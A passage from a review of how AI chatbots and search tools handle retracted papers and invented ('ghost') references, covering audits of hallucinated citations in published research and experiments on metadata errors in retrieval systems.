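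Some false claims were detailed. For one sound mathematics article, a model invented a complete retraction notice from the wrong journal, with a volume, page numbers and three papers that the authors had supposedly plagiarised. Thelwall also asked the models whether the articles contained clear methodological errors. They found some in 58% to nearly 100% of articles, depending on the model and journal, but called few articles retracted. Finding errors in an article was therefore not usually enough for a model to call it retracted.

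The low rate of false claims may not hold for papers by researchers with a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues using papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with more retractions than almost anyone else. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 50 of his retracted papers, 50 of his sound ones and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They called almost 18% of his sound papers retracted, but only about 4.5% of the other people's papers. A model would produce this pattern if it had learned that Boldt's papers are suspect, but not which ones.

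A user who doesn't ask about retraction is even less likely to hear of it. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 prominent articles that were retracted or under suspicion, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and ChatGPT gave 190 fairly high scores. The prompt asked for an assessment of quality, so the model may have learned of a retraction and not mentioned it.

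### Search tools on a handful of papers

Tools that search while answering could check whether a paper has been retracted, but they often repeat retracted findings without a warning. For its article *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), MIT Technology Review tested four tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions.

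Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT about retracted papers. According to MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Another article cites the same study as finding that ChatGPT used retracted work without acknowledgement in more than 70% of prompts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so one of them may miscite the study.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five recently retracted ones. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it was retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions acceptably for eight of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus,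 didn't manage this for any paper. Each tool's overviews included between two and eight of the retracted papers without a warning. A tool also passed the overview questions if it failed to find the retracted paper, so some passes reflect poor searching.

Aaron Tay, the librarian who also investigated ghost references, used fewer papers but looked more closely at how each tool failed. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes Tay's June 2025 tests, which used two papers from 2020. The first was a *Nature Communications* study of mentorship whose retraction got wide coverage. The journal that published the second retracted it quietly, and Tay found only one Retraction Watch post and a brief online comment about it.

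| Tool | Famous retraction | Quiet retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Warned | Warned |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Warned | No warning |
| Undermind | No warning | Warned |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |
| Elicit | Warned in one mode | Never found the paper |
| Scite assistant, SciSpace | No warning | Found the paper only with special effort |

Deep research tools, which run many web searches before writing a report, found the Retraction Watch post. The table covers only two papers, too few to rank the tools, but it suggests why they differ. ScholarQA probably found the famous retraction through later papers that discussed it, and no later paper discussed the quiet one. Undermind gave a warning when the title in its data included "RETRACTED" and none when it didn't.

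All these tests of search tools date from 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on current models.

### Where the warning gets lost

The simplest reason for a missing warning is that a model's training text is older than the retraction. If the journal retracts the barley article after developers have collected their text, the model can't have learned about the retraction. Searching would solve this, but better training wouldn't. The age of the training text can't explain Thelwall's results, because he chose only articles retracted much earlier.

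In Thelwall's test, the models probably failed to connect the retractions with the articles. A retraction notice is a separate document, and the original article may remain in the training text unmarked. Thelwall suggests that models either lose the information about the retraction or store it in a way that a title and abstract don't retrieve. The models did recognise some articles as retracted, so they had learned some of this information. To test these explanations, researchers could ask about the same 161 articles by author and topic, and then supply the first line of the notice. If a model had learned about a retraction, at least one of these cues should lead it to report one more often than it does for sound papers that are similarly well known.

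A search tool's index may have no flag for a retracted paper. Christian Salem, a co-founder of Consensus, told MIT Technology Review that until recently the company didn't have good retraction data. Undermind's two results fit this explanation best, because the same tool succeeded when the warning was in its data and failed when it wasn't.

But a flag in the index doesn't guarantee that a tool will mention the retraction. Tay found that Scite and Primo held correctly marked records and still summarised the papers without a warning. He also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM. None of them mentioned the retraction in its summary unless he asked. Correcting the index wouldn't help in such cases, because the developers haven't made the tools report what their data already contain.

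### Remedies for retractions

Publishers could start by putting the word "retracted" in the title. It stays with the article when a program copies only titles and abstracts, and it was enough for Undermind and for eight of the nine answers in Thelwall's accidental test. Copies that a university or a reader saved earlier won't have it.

Toolmakers can check every paper they retrieve against the free Retraction Watch list. Tay advises them to exclude retracted papers by default and, if a user wants them, to add the warning with an ordinary program rather than rely on the language model. For an uploaded PDF, the tool could extract the DOI and look it up, which would identify a retracted paper even if the PDF is an old copy without a retraction stamp.

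Only Consensus has before-and-after figures. After it added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, it cited five of MIT Technology Review's 21 papers in August 2025, down from 18 in June. The company may have known which papers the journalists had used, so a test on new papers would be more convincing. Elicit already removed papers that OpenAlex marked as retracted, and it still cited five. Tools also need a way to restore papers, because journals sometimes reinstate them. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) shows that Retraction Watch records reinstatements as a separate category, which a single true-or-false field can't represent.

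All of these checks depend on publishers reporting retractions consistently. In June 2024 NISO, the US standards organisation for libraries and publishers, issued *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*. It lists practices that cause confusion, such as using one DOI for both the article and the notice, or deleting a record instead of updating it, and specifies the metadata for a retracted article and for its notice. Indexes and websites that receive these data should show the article's status wherever they display it, offer it for download or format it as a citation. A reference to the barley article exported to a reference manager would then include the warning, which might also appear in the next paper that cites the article.

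The practice is voluntary. Staff from Crossref, Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature and the owner of Web of Science helped write it, which should encourage adoption, but nobody appears to have measured how many publishers follow it. The 26% of Crossref's retraction entries with a shared DOI include notices from long before 2024. Comparing the percentage for notices registered since July 2024 with the percentage for earlier years would show whether publishers have changed what they do.

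## Audits of published papers: separating invented references from ordinary errors

Tests of chatbots measure how often models invent references, but authors may notice and delete these before publishing. Several teams have therefore checked the reference lists of papers and preprints. Lists from before ChatGPT's release also show how many ghost references people produced without a chatbot, and therefore how many a model could have learned from those lists.

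### What a failed search can mean

If a program searches an index for the title in a reference and finds nothing, the work may not exist. Or the authors may have misprinted the title, the index may not cover the journal, or the software that read the PDF may have attached part of the next entry to the title.

These ordinary failures matter because ghost references are rare. If 15 of every 10,000 references are ghosts, a program that detects two-thirds of them and wrongly flags 1% of real references will flag about 10 ghosts and 100 real references.

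Some researchers check the flagged references by hand to separate invented ones from ordinary errors. Others accept that they can't tell which unmatched references are invented, and instead measure how much the share of unmatched references has risen since chatbots came into use.

### How 17% became 0.14%

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, January 2026) reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 recent survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. A reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors. İlter re-examined the data and in November replaced the paper with a correction that gives the figure as 0.14%.

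The original program read the references from PDFs. When the extraction software dropped the space after a DOI, the program treated the next words as part of the DOI, couldn't find the resulting identifier and counted the reference as a phantom. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, which left out a third of the total.

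For the correction, İlter took the references from the papers' LaTeX files. A new program looked up each DOI or arXiv identifier, compared the registered title with the cited one, and searched Crossref and OpenAlex if that failed. It recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", so a failed connection no longer counted against a reference. The program confirmed 8,645 of 9,281 references. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful ones with help from Claude. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that the program checked, 13 were fabricated.

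None of the 13 fabrications was among the 939 supposed phantoms in the first version. The new program confirmed 652 of the 939 as real works, and 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the original program had extracted nothing.

İlter gives a 95% range of 0.08% to 0.25% for the corrected rate. That range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats references as independent and 11 of the 13 were in two papers. No second person checked the verdicts.

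Nine of the 13 were chimeric references, and two of those gave the correct arXiv identifier for the paper they distorted. One cited Self-Refine, a 2023 paper, with an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. The other cited a 2025 preprint with two extra authors, an altered title and a conference where it had not appeared. Whether these two count as ghosts is debatable, since a reader who follows the identifier reaches a real paper.

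Chimeric references are hard for software to catch. İlter's program at first classed eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. A later step compared authors but flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. Five of the others had titles so altered that the search did not find the real paper, so the program had no author list to compare.

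Ordinary errors outnumbered fabrications by more than three to one. İlter counted 45 references that pointed to a real work but had a faulty identifier, a changed title or a changed author. One attributed a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A.". The illustrator's surname is Jońca, and İlter suspects that the mistake came from automatically harvested metadata. If so, an author repeated an error from a faulty record, and no language model was involved.

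### Conference papers checked by hand

Larger audits that include a manual check also find few invented references, but many more than in the past. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They extracted about 742,000 references and kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences. Software then flagged any title without a match of at least 90% in the databases, which left 2,950 papers to check by hand.

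They found at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and in 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures, because the filter skipped references to most other journals and conferences. But they also counted references that resembled a real paper and had at least two wrong details, so some of their cases are chimeric references or badly garbled real ones.

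Sakai and colleagues warn that such a reference doesn't prove that its author used a chatbot. They give three cases in which the error was already in a scholarly index:

- Semantic Scholar had cut off the title of a paper on evaluating language models after the words "for natural", and a conference paper cited it in that form.
- Google Scholar listed "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly an ACL 2024 paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. No such paper exists, yet at least two papers cite it.
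- For "Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning", Semantic Scholar omitted the first author, Alex Ray. Sakai and colleagues also report a wrong arXiv identifier for this paper, which has spread to hundreds of citations.

The first and third cases are metadata errors that authors copied, or could have copied, from an index. The origin of the second is unknown, though it may have begun as a chatbot's invention. Sakai and colleagues don't say how many of their 295 papers have errors of this kind, so the cases show that index errors can end up in published papers, but not how often this happens.

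In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched 113,588 references in computing-education papers published from 2021 to April 2026 and checked 464 suspicious ones by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained verifiably false details and several searches had failed to find a matching publication. Thirty references met that test, in 14 papers that all dated from 2025 or 2026. Thirteen of the 30 were wholly invented. The other 17 had the title of a real paper with at least some invented authors, and often a wrong venue or year.

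At the field's largest symposium, the number of verified cases rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The counts are small, but the same search found no verified cases from 2021 to 2024.

### Measuring the excess

Hand checks don't scale to millions of papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers without deciding which individual references were ghosts. They set aside the 18.2% of references that had no title and ran the rest through three steps:

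1. Software compares each title with Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and accepts close matches. This step matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removes references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and extracts badly parsed titles again. After this step, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.
3. Software searches Google Scholar for the remainder. It accepts a title if Google Scholar has the paper itself, a "citation" entry with at least three citations, or at least three records that contain the title.

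Some real works still fail all three steps, as they did before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as a baseline. For each later month they estimated

$$N_t = R_t \times \epsilon_t$$

where $R_t$ is the number of references in month $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ is the rise in the unmatched share since the baseline, comparing references to the same journals and conferences. If 1.0% of references had no match in November 2022 and 1.4% had none in a later month, the method would attribute four references in every 1,000 to hallucination. Misreadings like those that spoiled İlter's first version cancel out, provided they are as common in both months.

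The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed in all four archives:

| Archive | Rise in unmatched share by August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

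Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. This figure is more precise than their method allows, since their data end in August and they projected the last four months from a fitted curve. They also sampled only a tenth of PubMed Central and apparently scaled up the result, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total.

Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. For example, authors may now cite more papers that are too recent for the indexes to contain. But several features of the method push the estimate down:

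- Step 1 accepts near misses. The nonexistent rye title differs from the barley title by five inserted or deleted letters in a combined 109 characters, or about 5%, and the limit is 10%. The rye reference would count as real.
- The method checks titles only, so it would accept all 17 of the references in which Denny and colleagues found a real title with invented authors.
- Step 3 accepts ghosts that enough people have copied. "Education Governance and Datafication", with its 43 citations, would count as real, and "Distraction-based attack prompts" may need only one more citation.

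Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold of three so that a ghost would not count as real just because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that cited it. This is reasonable for a cautious estimate, but it excludes widely copied ghosts, which are the ones a model is most likely to learn.

The increase comes mostly from papers with a few unmatched references each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points.

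Peer review catches few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The estimate covers only preprints that journals accepted, and more than half of the 9,245 preprints with unmatched references had not appeared in a journal by December 2025.

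### The Lancet audit

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, audited 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Maxim Topaz led both this audit and the test of 26 models. The audit covered only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its identifier. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed mismatches that looked like formatting differences, and the software searched four databases for the rest. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the databases had its title.

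The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and in the roughly seven weeks of 2026 that the audit covered, it was one in 277. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabrications. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the software missed.

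The *Lancet* audit probably missed most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the audit found in more than three years. The most likely reason for the gap is that the audit required references to have a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference enters the audit only if a model, an author or a publisher's software has attached one that belongs to another paper. Topaz and colleagues say the 23% of references without an identifier are mostly websites, books and reports, but that group should also contain most of the invented references.

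Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is also too low, so the true number is probably higher than both. The two audits agree on the trend, which is more useful than the total for identifying a cause.

Most affected papers have one or two fabricated references, as on arXiv. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that only 246 papers had three or more. Those 246 papers must contain between 18% and 37% of all fabricated references, depending on how many of the other papers had two. İlter's result, in which two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references, is therefore compatible with the larger audits, though probably an extreme case.

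### What reference checkers catch and whom they accuse

Publishers and conference organisers want software to do this work before publication. The audits show how often a flag from such software is right:

| Audit | Flagged by software | Confirmed as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 (10%) |
| İlter, corrected program | 49 references | 5 (10%) |
| Denny and colleagues | 464 references | 30 (6%) |
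| Topaz and colleagues, after all filters | Sample of 500 entries | 91% |

The first three figures are close to the one in 11 from the hypothetical example, because ghosts are so rare that ordinary errors far outnumber them. The *Lancet* audit did far better by adding filters and searching more databases, but as a result it missed most ghosts.

The number of flags in a paper helps distinguish invented references from extraction errors. Sakai and colleagues found a hallucinated reference in only 5% of the papers with one flag, but in 61% of those with four and in all ten papers with nine or more. Extraction errors rarely occur that many times in one paper. However, two-thirds of the papers with hallucinated references had just one or two flags, so checking only papers with at least four would miss most of them.

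Errors in the checker's data can make a correct reference look wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't match the records of the ACM, a computing society that publishes journals and proceedings. In the largest category, 229 cases, the reference was correct in the printed paper but wrong in the ACM's copy. For example, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". A checker that read the ACM's data instead of the PDF would have attributed the publisher's errors to the authors.

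Checkers also differ in what they count as fake. *CiteAudit* presents a checker that looks for each reference among those already verified, then on the web and in scholarly databases. It labels a reference "fake" if the title, authors, identifier, venue or year conflicts with the evidence, apart from small differences such as those between a preprint and its published version. By that rule, most of the real works that İlter found with faulty identifiers would count as fake. The rule suits an author correcting a reference list before submission, but not an editor who wants to know whether somebody invented a source.

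In *CiteAudit*'s tests, the commercial checker GPTZero caught 72% of faulty references both from real documents (338 of 467) and among those the researchers had made (1,809 of 2,500). *CiteAudit* treats the equal rates as evidence that the artificial errors resemble real ones, but this evidence is weak because a checker can miss equal shares of two quite different kinds of error.

Simple identifier checks are the easiest to fool. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles. A checker has to compare the title behind the identifier with the one in the reference. Even this comparison would only partly have exposed the two chimeric references with correct arXiv identifiers, because their altered titles still resembled the real ones. Denny and colleagues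 also describe CiteTracer, which compares fields by fixed rules and uses a language model only for ambiguous cases. They recommend that software explain each flag and leave the decision to a person.

### Bans and retractions

In 2026 arXiv proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, according to Denny and colleagues, who cite a news report in *Nature*. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and estimated that 2.2% of their references were hallucinated by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators weren't checking reference lists then, so they presumably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. Moderation still let through 78.8% of all the hallucinated references in submissions.

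The case for a ban is that authors should have read what they cite, wherever they found the reference. An author who had looked for "Distraction-based attack prompts" would have found that it doesn't exist. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties because an author can copy a nonexistent reference from Google Scholar in good faith. They would rather give authors tools to check references before submission. A ban also needs a low rate of false accusations. If arXiv had relied on a program like İlter's first one, it would have accused many authors whose references were sound.

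When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the work. The university also reports that other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references.

### What the timing and the link with AI use show

Misprints, gaps in the indexes and careless copying all existed before 2022, so they can't by themselves explain a rise in ghost references that began in 2023. Such references were rare when only people produced them, and the spread of chatbots is by far the best explanation for the rise.

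More direct evidence comes from authors who admit what they did. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), describe a commentary on the ageing brain that PNAS retracted in July 2026. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed identifiers of their sources and asked it to format the references. Most of the dozen or so references it returned are in no public database. PubMed had the correct details under those identifiers, so an indexing error is an unlikely explanation. Copilot probably generated the references without looking them up.

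Zhao and colleagues also compared subfields of arXiv. They ran software that scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text on a sample of about 127,000 abstracts. Subfields with more AI-assisted abstracts had more hallucinated references. The correlation was 0.44, so AI use statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern.

This link is weaker evidence than the timing. The software scores the abstract, and an author may use a chatbot to polish English without asking it for references. Subfields that adopted AI quickly may also have grown quickly, with many new authors and many recent papers missing from indexes. Among similar arXiv papers, those with hallucinated references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023. Inexperience or haste could lead people both to use AI more and to check references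 less, though without a chatbot these would rarely have led to invented references.

The invented references resemble what models produce in recall tests. When Zhao and colleagues could match a name in a hallucinated reference to a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Models also favor prominent work when they cite from memory.

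It is harder to explain why the steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). That accounts for a delay until mid-2023, or until mid-2024 if most authors began using chatbots a year after ChatGPT's release. It doesn't explain the similar delay on arXiv, where preprints appear without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was newer tools that search the web and assemble references automatically. If so, some of these references came from pages the tools retrieved, not from the models' memory. But neither team knows which tools the authors used.

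Topaz and colleagues say their audit can't determine the cause, and they list paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, as another possible one. In 2025, one surgical journal published 11 papers that had the same two main co-authors and contained a total of 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can use chatbots, so the two explanations are compatible.

Even if chatbots caused nearly all of the rise, the audits don't show why chatbots produce ghost references. The number in print would have risen after 2022 whether the models were making up references or repeating old ghosts from their training text. The largest audit would have counted old ghosts with several citations as real. Ghosts were scarce before 2023, so the models had few to repeat, which makes repetition less likely to be a main cause. But the audits can't rule it out for the few ghosts that people had copied many times.

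Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references to nonexistent works already appears in Google Scholar as citations from other papers, so there are now more false references to copy. İlter points out that chimeric references would be useful for tracing this copying, because two people are unlikely to produce the same false combination of title, authors and identifier independently. Researchers could search for the nine chimeric references from the survey papers in later reference lists and in the answers of models trained after those surveys appeared.

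## Experiments with retrieval: errors a model reads while answering

A chatbot that searches the web can read a ghost reference published last month that is too recent to be in its training text. Retrieval therefore lets a bad record affect answers much sooner than pretraining does. Even one copy of a wrong year can have an effect if it is in the only record the system reads.

### From a question to a citation

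Suppose somebody asks whether barley recovers from flooding with salt water. A typical system works as follows:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search program compares each query with the stored records and returns the closest. It may compare words, or it may compare meanings with an embedding model such as Sentence-BERT.
3. The system places the text of those records, often only a title and an abstract, in the model's input.
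4. The model writes an answer from that text.
5. Either the model or an ordinary program writes the reference.

If Oppdal and Feld's record has no abstract, the search in step 2 can compare only the title and may miss the paper. If the abstract field contains some other text, the model summarises that text instead in step 4. If the record has the wrong year, the reference in step 5 may repeat it.

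### Papers that the search misses

Some systems can't find a paper at all if its abstract is missing. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* describes one, Logic Mill, which leaves out every work that has no English abstract in OpenAlex. Missing abstracts also affect prominent papers. *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports a July 2026 search for 200 cybersecurity papers whose abstracts the team already had. Semantic Scholar supplied an abstract for 163 and OpenAlex for 161, so a tool relying on either index alone would have lacked abstracts for nearly a fifth of the papers.

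Webster reports that AI search tools routinely miss important articles, and he suspects thin metadata is a main reason, though he gives no counts. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbots with web search in July 2026. They asked questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews, in which medical experts collect the trials on a question. On average, an answer named 39% of the studies the experts had included.

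Missing records probably explain little of that shortfall. ChatGPT named 63% of the studies, Claude 37% and Gemini 17%, and ChatGPT listed about four times as many studies per answer as Gemini. Together, the chatbots found 74% of the studies across all 720 answers. Publishers mostly withhold the abstracts of paywalled papers, so if missing abstracts were the main obstacle, the chatbots should have found open-access studies more often. Liu and colleagues found no such difference after allowing for a study's size, age and citation rate, although their sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. Only size clearly mattered, and each doubling of the number of participants raised the odds of retrieval by 50%.

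These chatbots search the open web, where a publisher's page may show an abstract that OpenAlex lacks. Tools that search only OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar could miss more papers because of missing abstracts. A fair test would run the same tool on the same index twice, once with the abstracts missing and once with them restored.

### Noise in titles and abstracts

Riddle's doctoral dissertation at Dalhousie University, *An analysis of Crossref and OpenAlex as external knowledge sources* (2026), comes closest to testing how faulty records affect a system with retrieval. In a random selection of Crossref records, 42% of titles and 63% of abstracts contained errors or noise. OpenAlex had 10% less missing information for the same works, but errors and noise remained.

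The figure for titles looks much worse than the result of the hand check of African journals, which found all 60 titles correct. Riddle's definition is probably much broader and includes flaws that wouldn't mislead a reader, such as leftover formatting code.

Riddle then tested two kinds of fault by making two altered sets of records and using each to answer a prepared list of questions with known answers, according to the project's code repository, *poppy-nicolette/Dissertation*.

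| Fault | Titles affected | Abstracts affected | Effect on the search | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding noise (garbled or leftover character codes) | 5.7% | 9.7% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Text in more than one language | 3.3% | 6.7% | Higher similarity scores with a multilingual embedding model | Less faithful with English-only models |

Faithfulness scores measure how closely an answer keeps to the retrieved text. An English-only model that reads a partly Spanish abstract is more likely to add claims that the abstract doesn't support. The benefit to the search is harder to interpret, because a higher similarity score doesn't necessarily mean the system found the right paper more often.

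The result for encoding noise is reassuring but unsurprising, since a reader can still understand an abstract in which an ampersand has turned into a string of code. The two faults together affect at most 16.4% of abstracts, so nearly half of all abstracts had only faults that Riddle didn't test. Neither experiment used an abstract that belongs to another text, the fault most likely to make a model say something false about a paper.

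The nearest evidence on that fault comes from general questions. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 each abandoned a correct answer in about 56% of cases when every retrieved passage was wrong. They also did so more often when just one passage in three was wrong. A model that reads the wrong abstract for the barley paper would probably repeat the error even more often, because it is unlikely to have learned what Oppdal and Feld found.

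Riddle's design would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could swap abstracts between records without changing the titles, then ask the same questions. A model might detect that a title about barley doesn't match an abstract about heart surgery. It would be much less likely to detect a swap between two barley papers from the same journal, so the experiment should include both kinds of swap.

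### Details that the model writes itself

A model may get a reference wrong even when its search finds the right paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references, with a labelled field for each detail. All three models could search the web, and did so for 97% of the entries.

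Of the 23,103 fields that applied, 83.6% were correct and 10.1% were missing. Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% belonged to a different paper. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Accuracy depended heavily on the paper:

| Field | Popular papers, 2010–2022 | Little-cited papers, 2015–2025 | Recent papers, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97% | 90% | 80% |
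| Title | 91% | 74% | 72% |
| Year | 99% | 88% | 67% |
| Journal or conference | 97% | 88% | 67% |
| Volume | 90% | 83% | 57% |
| Issue number | 74% | 72% | 59% |
| Pages | 93% | 75% | 41% |
| DOI | 90% | 73% | 52% |

The figures for authors overstate the models' accuracy, because the request already included the first author's name and the check compared only that surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to match, accuracy fell from 91% to 80%. The low figures for titles are mostly due to differences in wording or formatting.

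Liu and colleagues found errors in only 3.0% of their chatbots' citations. However, they hadn't asked for a particular format, and they counted a citation as identifiable even if it gave only a trial's name or a link, which leaves fewer details that could be wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they search, because accuracy falls for papers that are too new or too obscure for the model to have learned. But recent papers are also harder to look up. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training ended before either group appeared. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers. The gap between popular and recent papers therefore reflects both weak memory and poor or missing records, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

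They also suspect that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them. They couldn't confirm this, because the companies don't reveal which details a model took from a page. The label "fabricated" doesn't confirm it either, because a field received that label if it didn't resemble the correct value and didn't clearly belong to another paper, and nobody searched for a source. In one example, Gemini gave pages 539–547 for a well-known conference paper on social networks, where the answer key has 548–556. Some published reference lists also give 539–547, so Gemini may have copied the numbers rather than invented them.

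### Looking the record up afterwards

As a remedy, Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a program called clibib. Given a DOI or another identifier, it fetches a record through the service that the reference manager Zotero uses, which draws on Crossref, PubMed and other databases. They tried it in two ways:

- The model could call clibib while writing the entry. For GPT-5 and Claude, this raised accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, but it also spoiled 4.8% of the fields that had been correct.
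- The model wrote an entry, an ordinary program fetched the record, and the model then revised its entry with both in front of it. For all three models together, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision spoiled only 0.8% of the correct fields.

Rao and Callison-Burch credit the better result to separating searching from revising, but another difference may matter as much. When the model called clibib itself, it first had to find the paper's DOI or web address. In the two-step version, the program took these from the researchers' own data, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. That advantage probably explains part of why GPT-5 corrected 57% of the fields it had taken from another paper in the two-step version, compared with 15% when it had to find the identifier itself.

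The service also supplied part of the answer key, which could make the remedy look better than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch reply that the gain was larger in the three subjects where they had compared the key with DBLP, an index of computer science, or with PubMed, and smallest in materials science, where they had not. This partly answers the concern, but DBLP contained only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers. Materials science also started with the joint highest accuracy, so it had less room to improve.

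### A ghost reference confirmed by a search

Tay's test with "Education Governance and Datafication" shows how a search can make a model's answer worse. The free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-5.2 Instant at the time, said this nonexistent article was real and gave as its source a web page from another journal that had only cited it.

A citation is usually good evidence that a work exists, because nearly all cited works do. But the search found no trace of the article itself, such as a publisher's page or a DOI, and that should have raised doubt. The paid version, which reasoned before answering, occasionally identified the reference as fake because it had found the social media post that exposed it.

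This is a single case, with one ghost reference and models that OpenAI has since replaced. It shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Liu and colleagues' data suggest that it is uncommon in clinical medicine. Only 23 of their chatbots' citations matched no real publication. All came from Claude, and they made up less than 1% of its citations. But those questions asked for studies on a topic, whereas someone who asks for a particular title has already suggested to the model that it exists.

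A larger test could use ghosts that auditors have already confirmed, such as the 13 that İlter found and "Distraction-based attack prompts". Researchers would ask chatbots with search whether each ghost exists, and ask the same about equally obscure real papers, so that a chatbot couldn't do well by calling everything fake. Grouping the ghosts by the number of pages that cite them would show whether each additional citation makes a chatbot more likely to say that a ghost exists.

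### Citing by identifier

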